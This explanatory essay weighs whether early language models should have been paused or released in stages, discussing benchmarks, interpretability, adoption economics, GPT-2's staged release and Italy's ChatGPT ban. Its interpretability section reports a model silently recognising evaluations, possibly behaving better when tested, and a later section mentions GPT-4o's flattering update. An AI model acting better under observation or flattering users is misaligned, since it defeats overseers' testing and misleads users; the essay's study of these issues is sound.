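By late 2026, AI had helped produce computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions both achievements, then shows that leading models still fail at questions most people find easy.

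The proofs refute the claim that models can only repeat their training text, since that text did not contain the proofs. They do not settle the subtler argument about meaning, because a proof checker accepts any proof whose steps follow from the rules, and following rules does not require experience of the things words refer to.

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers used the six tries to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. Claude Opus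 5.5 was right 91.2 percent of the time on a single try but scored 63.0 percent on this measure.

If mistakes were random, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. A tester who asks each question once will miss many of those inconsistent failures.

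These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. People working with pen and paper answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try.

But different tasks are hard for people and for models. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best with pictures and worst at mathematical and rule-following tasks, and models did the reverse. Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. Someone who assumes that a model can count the mugs in a picture because it can prove theorems will therefore trust it on a task it does badly.

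The wording of an answer gives limited warning of failure. An AI judge that examined the failures found an expression of doubt or an alternative answer in 39 percent of those from Anthropic's models, 14 percent from Google's and 7 percent from OpenAI's.

### Trust without checking

Bender suggested in *ChatGP-why* that a search tool is arguably more dangerous at 95 percent accuracy than at 70 percent, a point Weidinger and colleagues had also made about rare errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. People distrust it, so they catch nine errors in ten and miss 30. The tool then improves until it gets only 50 wrong, but people relax, catch only one error in ten, and miss 45. Better accuracy still helps if people keep checking, so a lot depends on how a company presents its product.

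Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, blame some of the misplaced trust on companies that describe their software as "reasoning" and build chatbots that call themselves "I". Gebru and colleagues had earlier made much the same complaint about the pause letter's references to digital minds. Someone who believes that models do understand language can accept most of this criticism, since the work of a knowledgeable colleague who is wrong one time in 20 also needs checking.

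The rules Bender proposed for using synthetic text do not depend on the octopus thought experiment either. Under these rules, either the content should be unimportant or people should be able to check it thoroughly and efficiently. The developer should test the software for its intended use and should not change it without users knowing, and a person or organisation should answer for what it produces. Bender thought that practising a foreign language or writing dialogue for game characters might qualify, but that search did not.

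Whether ChatGPT understood language was a poor reason to delay it. No test available in 2022 would have settled the question, and philosophers would probably still have disagreed a year later. ChatGPT's unreliability was a much better reason. OpenAI already knew that InstructGPT often made up information and that ChatGPT's wrong answers could sound plausible. That evidence supported keeping the chatbot out of uses such as medical advice, where many people could not check its answers.

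### Looking inside a model

*Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of Anthropic's research, begins by saying that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. Engineers can read every parameter and repeat every calculation, but they usually cannot explain why those calculations led to one answer and not another. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the calculations, connect them with concepts, and change them to see whether the answer changes. Karvonen and Marks used this approach to reduce bias in hiring decisions.

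*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) shows what such research can find. As a model processes text, it produces activations, the vectors that hold its internal state. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary words, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both copies received a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation came to the original. A vague description makes the activation hard to rebuild, so training pushes the descriptions to carry more information.

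Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that Claude took the situation to be a test, although it had not written this. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with customers. The method also picked up user traits, such as gender or occupation, that a model could infer from context, which could help researchers trace hidden bias.

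The training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the numbers, not for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude by other means.

Such research also bears on the octopus thought experiment, since Piantadosi and Hill had argued that only a model's internal states could show what it means by its words. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and concluded that it was increasingly hard to call models mere imitators. They also found that models, unlike people, use many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. If so, a model may understand something in one setting and fail in a similar one, which would fit the results of Kelly and colleagues.

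Interpretability researchers have lowered their ambitions. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to work it could test against particular safety goals. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully, but it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

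### Understanding as a condition of release

If OpenAI had promised to wait until somebody fully understood its models, ChatGPT would still be unreleased in December 2026. We do not require full understanding of other technologies before using them. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Aircraft designers relied for decades on equations of fluid flow without knowing whether the solutions could break down.

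People accept this ignorance because other safeguards partly make up for it. Regulators want trials before approving a medicine for a particular use, and they collect reports of side effects afterward. Pilots fly within set limits, and investigators study accidents. In November 2022 ChatGPT had weaker versions of these safeguards: OpenAI's own tests, a warning about errors and a request for feedback. Asking for better ones would have been fair, and much fairer than asking for a complete theory of the model.

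Still, understanding matters more for a language model than for a pill, because a model might behave differently when it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 could apparently recognise a test without mentioning it. If models can do that, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety, and researchers need some way to examine how the models work internally. This worry was mostly theoretical in 2022, so it is a stronger reason for caution about today's models than it was for delaying ChatGPT.

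### What a halt would have done to the research

A release pause would barely have hindered the companies' own interpretability teams. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and public access to a chatbot does not let users see its activations.

Outside researchers would have lost more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from universities and small research groups as well as the large companies. Unless a company lets outside researchers see inside its models, they need models they can download, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their tool for popular open models. A pause that covered downloadable models would have delayed this work. That is awkward for advocates of caution, because downloadable models, which nobody can recall, are the ones they have most reason to fear.

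A training pause at the level of GPT-4 would have left researchers plenty to study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got their method to work on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, as well as on Opus 4.6. But the method uses copies of the model to write the descriptions, so weaker models might have written worse ones. A pause would also have delayed research on unspoken awareness of tests in a model as capable as Opus 4.6, though it would have delayed the public's exposure to that model by just as long.

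A pause would at least have given researchers time to study one generation of models before the next replaced it. But more than three and a half years after GPT-4 appeared, the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had put full understanding aside for more immediate work. A six-month pause might have given them better tools, but not the mathematical explanation of safety that Yudkowsky wanted before training resumed.

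## Do harms come to light by waiting or by use?

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that societies tend to regulate technologies too late. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Other scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma.

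*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that people also acquire an interest in keeping a technology once they have built their work around it.

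Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasting was hopeless. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and fix cheaply, and to avoid relying on any single one. Croy objected that this costs money. A developer cannot sensibly decide how much to spend on spotting and correcting errors without some idea of how bad they will be.

Croy also thought Collingridge exaggerated our ignorance. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. ChatGPT was more like the electric car, at least for bias and false output. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues had marked 11 of their 21 risks as already observed, so Collingridge's dilemma applies mainly to the other ten. A pause would have helped with those if people could have learned about them with time alone, but it would have delayed the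 learning if that required use.

### When time alone brings knowledge

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which people learn about a new technology's harms by waiting. Each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as a real example, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

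Let µ be the estimated chance that a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes people more confident, so µ falls, at the rate

λµ(1 − µ)

where λ measures how soon a disaster would strike if there is going to be one. A sector should switch once

G > µληL

Here G is what the sector would gain now by switching, η is the chance that it could not switch back, and L is everything it would lose later if it were stuck. Early on, µ is high and only the sectors with the least to lose should switch. As µ falls, other sectors should follow, with the most dangerous uses last.

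In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20 percent, the average wait for one at 20 years, the chance of being stuck with the technology at one half, and the damage at one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement lengthens the plan because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when the gains keep growing.

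Without regulation, companies switch to a new technology too early because they count only the damage they will suffer themselves. A social media company, for example, may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors while allowing it in the others. This resembles the use-by-use approval that Khlaaf and others proposed for language models.

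The 40- and 60-year figures are not advice about chatbots, because they are based on assumed damages far larger than those of a biased hiring tool. They are also based on an assumed average wait of 20 years, whereas researchers had documented the bias before ChatGPT existed. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of use "mostly for simplicity", and that early adoption might in practice speed up learning or increase the risk.

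### When only use brings knowledge

The economist Joshua Gans changed that assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, describes two periods. After the first, if no harm has appeared, a regulator's estimate of the chance that AI is harmful falls from µ to

µ(1 − s) / [µ(1 − s) + 1 − µ]

where s is the chance that the first period would have exposed the harm if there was one. Gans sets s equal to x, the share of possible users who adopt AI in that period. To express Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in the same formula, he sets s equal to a constant, which stays the same even if nobody uses AI at all. He calls this "lab learning".

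This is the assumption on which the two models differ. Suppose the estimate, µ, is 20 percent. In Gans's model, if nobody uses AI, it is still 20 percent a year later. If half of the possible users adopt AI and nothing goes wrong, it falls to 11 percent.

Early use can therefore be worth a loss. Let b be the benefit of full use for one period and d the damage if AI is harmful, with d larger than b, and let δ be the weight the regulator gives to the second period. If the regulator can withdraw AI, adopting it fully is worth

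b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless. The total is positive when µ, the chance of harm, is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 39 percent. It would be 25 percent for a regulator who could learn nothing from the first period. A regulator who can learn, and who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent, should therefore go ahead to find out whether AI is harmful, despite an expected loss in the first period.

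The results change when AI cannot be withdrawn. The table compares a regulator who can learn with one who cannot. An optimist here is someone who, before learning anything, expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By use (Gans) | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may try some |
| By time (Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption) | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

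So the two models differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both imply that an optimist should slow down when adoption is permanent. This applies to a developer who thinks a language model is probably fine and is about to publish files that anyone can copy.

Gans assumes that if everyone uses a harmful AI, its harm will come to light. This assumption fits a chatbot that insults people much better than a hiring program whose bias no single applicant can see. That kind of bias may have almost no chance of coming to light however many people use the program, and waiting doesn't improve that chance unless somebody runs a test.

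### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these assumptions. A company has a model with an 80% chance of being harmless. In the first period, full release is worth 2 (in, say, billions of dollars) if the model is harmless and −6 if it is harmful. All later periods together are worth 10 or −20, respectively. Full use for one period always reveals whether the model is harmful, and the example assumes for now that a trial at one tenth of the scale does too.

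| Decision | Sum | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release with no way back | 0.8 × (2 + 10) + 0.2 × (−6 − 20) | 4.4 |
| Wait one period; time reveals the truth | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8.0 |
| Wait one period; only use reveals the truth, and the later release is final | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) | 4.0 |
| Release; withdrawal always works | 0.8 × (2 + 10) + 0.2 × (−6) | 8.4 |
| Trial at one tenth; withdrawal always works | 0.1 × (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6) + 0.8 × 10 | 8.04 |
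| Release; withdrawal fails half the time | 8.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 | 6.4 |
| Trial at one tenth; withdrawal fails half the time | 8.04 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 | 7.84 |

Waiting is worth twice as much if the truth emerges over time as it is if the truth emerges only through use. The option to withdraw the model nearly doubles the value of releasing it. The trial is always nearly as good as the best choice, even when withdrawal fails half the time, because a failed withdrawal leaves only a tenth of the harm in place.

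Full release is better than the trial only when withdrawal fails less than 10 percent of the time. At 10 percent, both are worth 8.0, as is waiting if time will reveal the truth. Above 10 percent, waiting is slightly better than the trial if time will reveal the truth, and far worse if it won't. A company that doesn't know whether it will should run the trial.

The ranking also depends on the first period doing more good than harm on average. If a harmful model did damage of 10 in that period instead of 6, the trial would be worth more, at 7.96 compared with 7.6 for a release that could always be withdrawn. The sums combine everyone's gains and losses, so they do not show whether the people who gain from the model are the ones it harms. That question was a large part of the objection Bender, Gebru and their colleagues raised.

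The assumption most favourable to the trial is that it reveals the truth. If a trial at one tenth of the scale had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a harmful model, as in Gans's model, the company would usually see nothing wrong and then release the model for good. The value would fall to

0.04 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (−20) = 4.44

which is hardly better than releasing it with no way back. A small trial is worth running only if somebody looks for the harm in it.

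### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

People learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it, and some side effects appear only after enough people have used it for long enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure.

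The regulator gets the best worst-case outcome from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator sets at each date based on the evidence so far. ChatGPT, which a million people signed up for in five days, might have been limited to 10,000 users in the first month and 100,000 in the next, with each increase depending on what the previous month had shown.

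The regulator does not need to know what the company knows. The company is more eager to expand than society is, so if it stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its restraint too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule halfway, because each cap is the best choice given the evidence at the time. By contrast, a regulator who learns during a fixed moratorium that the technology is safe will want to end the moratorium early. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, proposed a simpler rule that combined a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments.

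Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 pause letter "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This is their reading of events, not a result of their model, and families who have sued over deaths they link to chatbots would dispute it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. Still, their rule is a more precise version of the drug-style trials that Rempel Garner and Marcus proposed in February 2023. Because the regulator raises the cap when the evidence improves, the rule also answers, at least on paper, the complaint that those trials had no clear end.

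### Faults a laboratory could find

Tests with swapped names and dialects can expose most of the bias described so far without a public release. Testers can also find invented facts, such as Galactica's, before release. Early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found wrong answers to financial calculations, according to Fortune (2023), but employees could have found those errors earlier by checking the calculations themselves.

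For faults like these, Acemoglu and Lensman are roughly right to assume that people could have learned while the product stayed off the market. But in their model people learn simply as time passes, while in practice somebody has to do the research. Hofmann and colleagues published their dialect results in 2024, although their method needed only pairs of tweets and access to the models. A year's delay in 2022 would have exposed that prejudice only if someone had thought to look for it and OpenAI had let them. Gans similarly concludes that a government that chooses delay also needs policies to ensure the research happens.

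### Bing's long conversations

Some faults depend on what people do with a product, which developers often predict wrongly. Microsoft (2023) had worked with GPT-4 for months before OpenAI released it to the public. But Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, written after a week of use by early testers, reported that people were chatting with the search engine for entertainment, which the company had not fully foreseen. In conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended.

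In a later post to its testers, Microsoft announced a limit of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per person each day. It said about 1 percent of conversations had run to 50 messages or more. At that rate, 300 conversations have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that long. So a few hundred volunteers using Bing as they liked would probably have shown Microsoft how people would use it, while employees typing short search queries could have run thousands of tests without finding out.

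Microsoft found the mistake within a week and corrected it with a limit that affected few people, a remedy Collingridge would probably have approved of. This is the best kind of evidence for learning by use, but it supports a small trial rather than a launch to the whole public.

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is harder to classify. OpenAI had asked its testers to focus on tone and style, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI. A laboratory test for flattery could have caught the fault, but OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse. A tester with a new account cannot see that effect, because it takes both use and time to appear, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model.

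### Rare harms and harms that need a crowd

A small trial will probably miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 3,000 people has about a 3 percent chance of including at least one victim, and a company would need about 300,000 people for a 95 percent chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the same rate, 5,000 of them would be seriously harmed.

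Even then the company might not recognise the harm. If it is a mental breakdown, some users would have had one anyway, so to tell whether the chatbot contributed, the company has to compare its users with similar people who do not use it. For rare harms, the practical choice is between looking for warning signs in a trial, such as a chatbot that endorses delusions, and counting victims after release.

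Other harms do not exist until many people use the technology at once. Gans points out that a laboratory can find the direct effects of AI but not how everyone else will respond to it. In schools, chatbots may make students' work harder to assess and discourage them from learning, but may also give them a personal tutor. A trial in one class would reveal little about whether the harms outweigh the benefit once every student has a chatbot and teachers have changed their assignments. Gans also expects people to write less for the public if language models can do it for them, which would leave future models with less human writing to learn from. Bender and colleagues predicted that models would amplify bias by training on one another's output, which would also depend on widespread use.

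Collingridge's dilemma is most serious in these cases, because only wide use reveals the harm, and wide use also makes it hard to undo. OpenAI can replace a hosted model in a day, but a school cannot restore its old way of teaching as quickly. Trials across whole schools or towns would help, since they would show how people respond to one another while limiting the damage. They would work better for a product sold to schools than for a free website that any pupil can open at home.

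### When a month of pause is worth most

Even a pause that brings knowledge has a best time. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates it for a pause in developing more powerful AI. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) The danger here is a permanent loss of human control. A month of pause reduces the total danger by about

mA − w

where m is the proportion by which a month of safety research cuts all later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger that existing models pose during the month.

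In Gan's main scenario, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan measures danger on a scale where 75 percent corresponds to 1.386. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the danger by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. This benefit shrinks as the models get stronger, because existing models become more dangerous and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good.

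A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for building stronger models moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent. Delaying the pause makes a noticeable difference only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early findings also go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, but starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about three percentage points more than starting immediately.

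Gan also finds that a pause in which nobody learns anything can reduce risk, even though existing models stay in use. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory afterward spends less time in the dangerous stages. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. This assumes that building stronger models faster does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the result can reverse, which is a long-standing concern about computing power that accumulates during a halt.

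The percentages are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, most of which Gan took from a research group called the AI Futures Project. Gan set the assumed productivity of safety research to match the group's estimate that strict regulation would reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. The timing result is more robust than the estimated size of the benefit, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

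The scenario also begins with AI far more capable than ChatGPT was in 2022, but the trade-off between m and w still helps in judging a pause over bias. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left biased models on sale, so w would have included all the harm they were doing, and m might have been close to zero because the letter did not require anyone to work on bias. Holding ChatGPT back in 2022 would have kept its share of w at zero, but m would still have depended on how much testing anyone did.

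## What happened when models were held back: GPT-2 and Italy's ChatGPT ban

Two cases in which people had to wait for a language model, or do without one, are well documented. In 2019 OpenAI kept its full GPT-2 model from the public for nine months. In 2023 ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. Both cases show how people used the time and some of what they lost, though neither was a general pause.

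### GPT-2's four stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, starting with the smallest.

| Month | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the models' social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

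*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains why OpenAI delayed releasing the larger GPT-2 models. Larger models write more coherent text, which makes them more useful to someone who wants to mass-produce fake news or impersonate people by email. OpenAI planned to use what it learned from each model to decide about releasing the next. It also hoped the delay would give the public time to become a little more suspicious of what they read.

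Four outside institutions worked with OpenAI in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written news, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting GPT-2's text, and the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement, used the larger models through a secure interface, or did both. The negotiations took a lot of work, and some failed.

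### What researchers learned in nine months

In the Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article and had each write the rest. They picked the three or four most readable of each model's 20 attempts and asked people whether the stories were credible. People found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 percent of the time and the two larger models' stories credible around 75 percent of the time, which was statistically similar to the rating for real articles.

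A propagandist who wants thousands of stories can't pick them by hand, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study with a fully automated process. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the previous increase in size, and it improved the best stories more than the average ones. By this measure, most of the added danger came from models that were already public in August, so withholding the largest model until November gave people little protection. Some readers in the study noticed mistakes or missing sources but still trusted the story because it seemed plausible.

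OpenAI built a detector that could tell the largest model's text from human writing with about 95 percent accuracy. But half the passages in the test were machine-written, and few real collections of text are like that. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments on a website are machine-written and the detector misclassifies about 5 percent of each kind. It would catch 95 of the machine-written comments but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged comments. The detector was also less accurate with short passages, and needed roughly 70 English words to reach 90 percent accuracy.

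Detectors trained on a smaller model's text were worse at recognising text from a larger one. This was a problem for staged release, because people who had practised on the early models would have been poorly prepared for the last one. OpenAI's samples from May helped because researchers could use them to train detectors for the largest model before the public could download it.

Some researchers thought that withholding models would weaken defences against machine-written fakes. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a fake-news generator called GROVER, argued that the best detector of machine-written text is the model that wrote it, so developers should release their models. OpenAI's results partly contradict this, because its best detector was based on a different kind of model. The Middlebury researchers found that GROVER's detector did much worse on GPT-2's output after they trained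 GPT-2 further on extremist writing. It still caught a small share of the fakes and almost never flagged human writing, so a few flagged texts from one account would be good grounds for suspicion.

Research on bias was less advanced. OpenAI tested the models for bias by gender, race, religion and language and found, for example, that GPT-2 associated the word "criminal" with men. The largest model did not differ significantly from the next largest in gender, racial or religious bias. No standard tests existed, and the University of Oregon was still developing its own set of tests when OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI published its findings with advice for users, but Solaiman and colleagues describe no attempt to make GPT-2 less biased during the nine months before the full release.

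OpenAI also watched for misuse on websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which had declined by mid-May, but found nobody writing code for it. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought the press coverage of GPT-2 had attracted them. Skilled criminals and governments are much harder to observe. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, but not what they had done with it.

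### The students who rebuilt GPT-2

OpenAI could not keep others from building similar models while it held back GPT-2. Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking with other researchers. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could build one.

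About six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, it was no longer the only one deciding whether the public could have a model like it. OpenAI conceded that secrecy was not workable, since it had already described the model and released smaller versions. It also could not find out how far most of the other projects had got, because researchers usually keep their work private until they publish.

Some other developers showed restraint without any law requiring it. GROVER's developers released their model in steps, and the company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models. Leahy's change of mind shows that persuasion can work, but it took only two students who disagreed to put a copy online.

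### Whether the delay worked

Altman has called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, and the lack of visible misuse fits that view. But the delay may instead have prevented misuse by giving researchers time to build detectors before the strongest model came out. No one can tell which explanation is right without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released that model immediately.

Releasing the full GPT-2 model in August instead of November would probably have done little visible harm in those three months. Anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version from August on, its stories were nearly as believable as the full model's, and OpenAI had found no significant misuse of it by November. The evidence is weaker for the months before August, because only less capable models were public then.

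OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 was still reasonable given the evidence in February 2019. OpenAI did not know how believable the text was, how well anyone could detect it or how quickly others could copy the model, and nine months later it had at least partial answers. The delay also seems to have done little harm, since programmers and writers used the versions they had to build tools for completing code and correcting grammar.

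OpenAI could have learned most of what it did about GPT-2 without a public release. Its partners could study credibility, detection and bias with private access, and only the search for misuse required a publicly available model. OpenAI could have arranged similar outside studies of ChatGPT before November 2022, and published the results on bias and invented facts before a million people signed up. The GPT-2 case suggests that such studies would have measured these faults, but gives no reason to expect that the studies would have fixed them.

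In June 2026, the US government requested customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6, a stricter kind of staged access than GPT-2's. In the last stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI put model files online that anyone could download and keep, so the delay only postponed whatever risk there was. A developer can still withdraw a hosted model after releasing it.

OpenAI had already run into problems with approving users one by one when it shared GPT-2. Every agreement needed detailed negotiation, so Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting people once and then giving them access to several models. They also warned that each additional partner makes a leak more likely, and that private sharing can be unfair to researchers without much computing power.

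### Why Italians lost ChatGPT

By March 2023 ChatGPT had been public for four months, and some Italians already relied on it at work. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, began investigating after press reports of a bug on 20 March (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). The bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). On 30 March the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

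The Garante's concerns were about privacy and children, not bias. Apart from the leak, it questioned whether OpenAI had any legal basis for training its models on people's personal data, whether the company had told those people enough about this, and why it did not check users' ages.

On 11 April the Garante suspended its order and set conditions, including an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training, and added an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The age check was meant to keep out children under 13.

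The Garante got these changes within a month because it had legal power over the company and could specify the changes it wanted. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published eight days before the order, had no legal force and set no condition for resuming. A regulator with a short list of demands may therefore need much less than the six months the letter proposed to get changes made.

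However, OpenAI could meet some of the Garante's demands quickly, because adding a notice or an age check does not require a new model. Whether OpenAI had been entitled to train on people's data was much harder to resolve, because the model had already learned from it, and letting people object to future training does not undo that. Bias would have been more like this second problem. A demand to correct it would probably have kept ChatGPT out of Italy for much longer, or ended with OpenAI promising to correct it later.

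A later European pause avoided this difficulty. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection authority persuaded Meta to delay training language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta went ahead almost a year later, with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical measures such as removing identifying details from the data. Because Meta had not yet trained on the posts, users could still keep theirs out.

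### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros. It found that the company had not reported the March 2023 leak to the regulator and had started using people's data for training before identifying a legal basis. It also found that OpenAI had provided inadequate privacy information, had no age checks, and had not carried out the information campaign the regulator had ordered. It told OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

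On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under European Union data protection law, a company with a base in the Union generally deals with one lead authority, in the country of that base. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so each country's authority could act. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

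Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, dispute the ruling. They doubt that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If they are right, and the court's reasoning stands, nobody in Europe may be able to penalise OpenAI for what it did when it launched ChatGPT. Several other European authorities had opened investigations, but none had issued a final decision about that period by March 2026. In May 2026, as PPC Land notes, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

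Italy's case is discouraging for anyone who would rather punish harm after release than check a product beforehand. The emergency order led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, while the penalty took 19 months and was overturned on a technicality.

### How economists measured the block

The block came without warning and applied to one country, which gave economists a rare chance to measure what access to ChatGPT was worth. They could not simply compare Italians' output before and during the block, because Easter fell in the middle of it and people would have worked less anyway. They therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in similar countries from the change in Italy:

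effect = (Italy during − Italy before) − (others during − others before)

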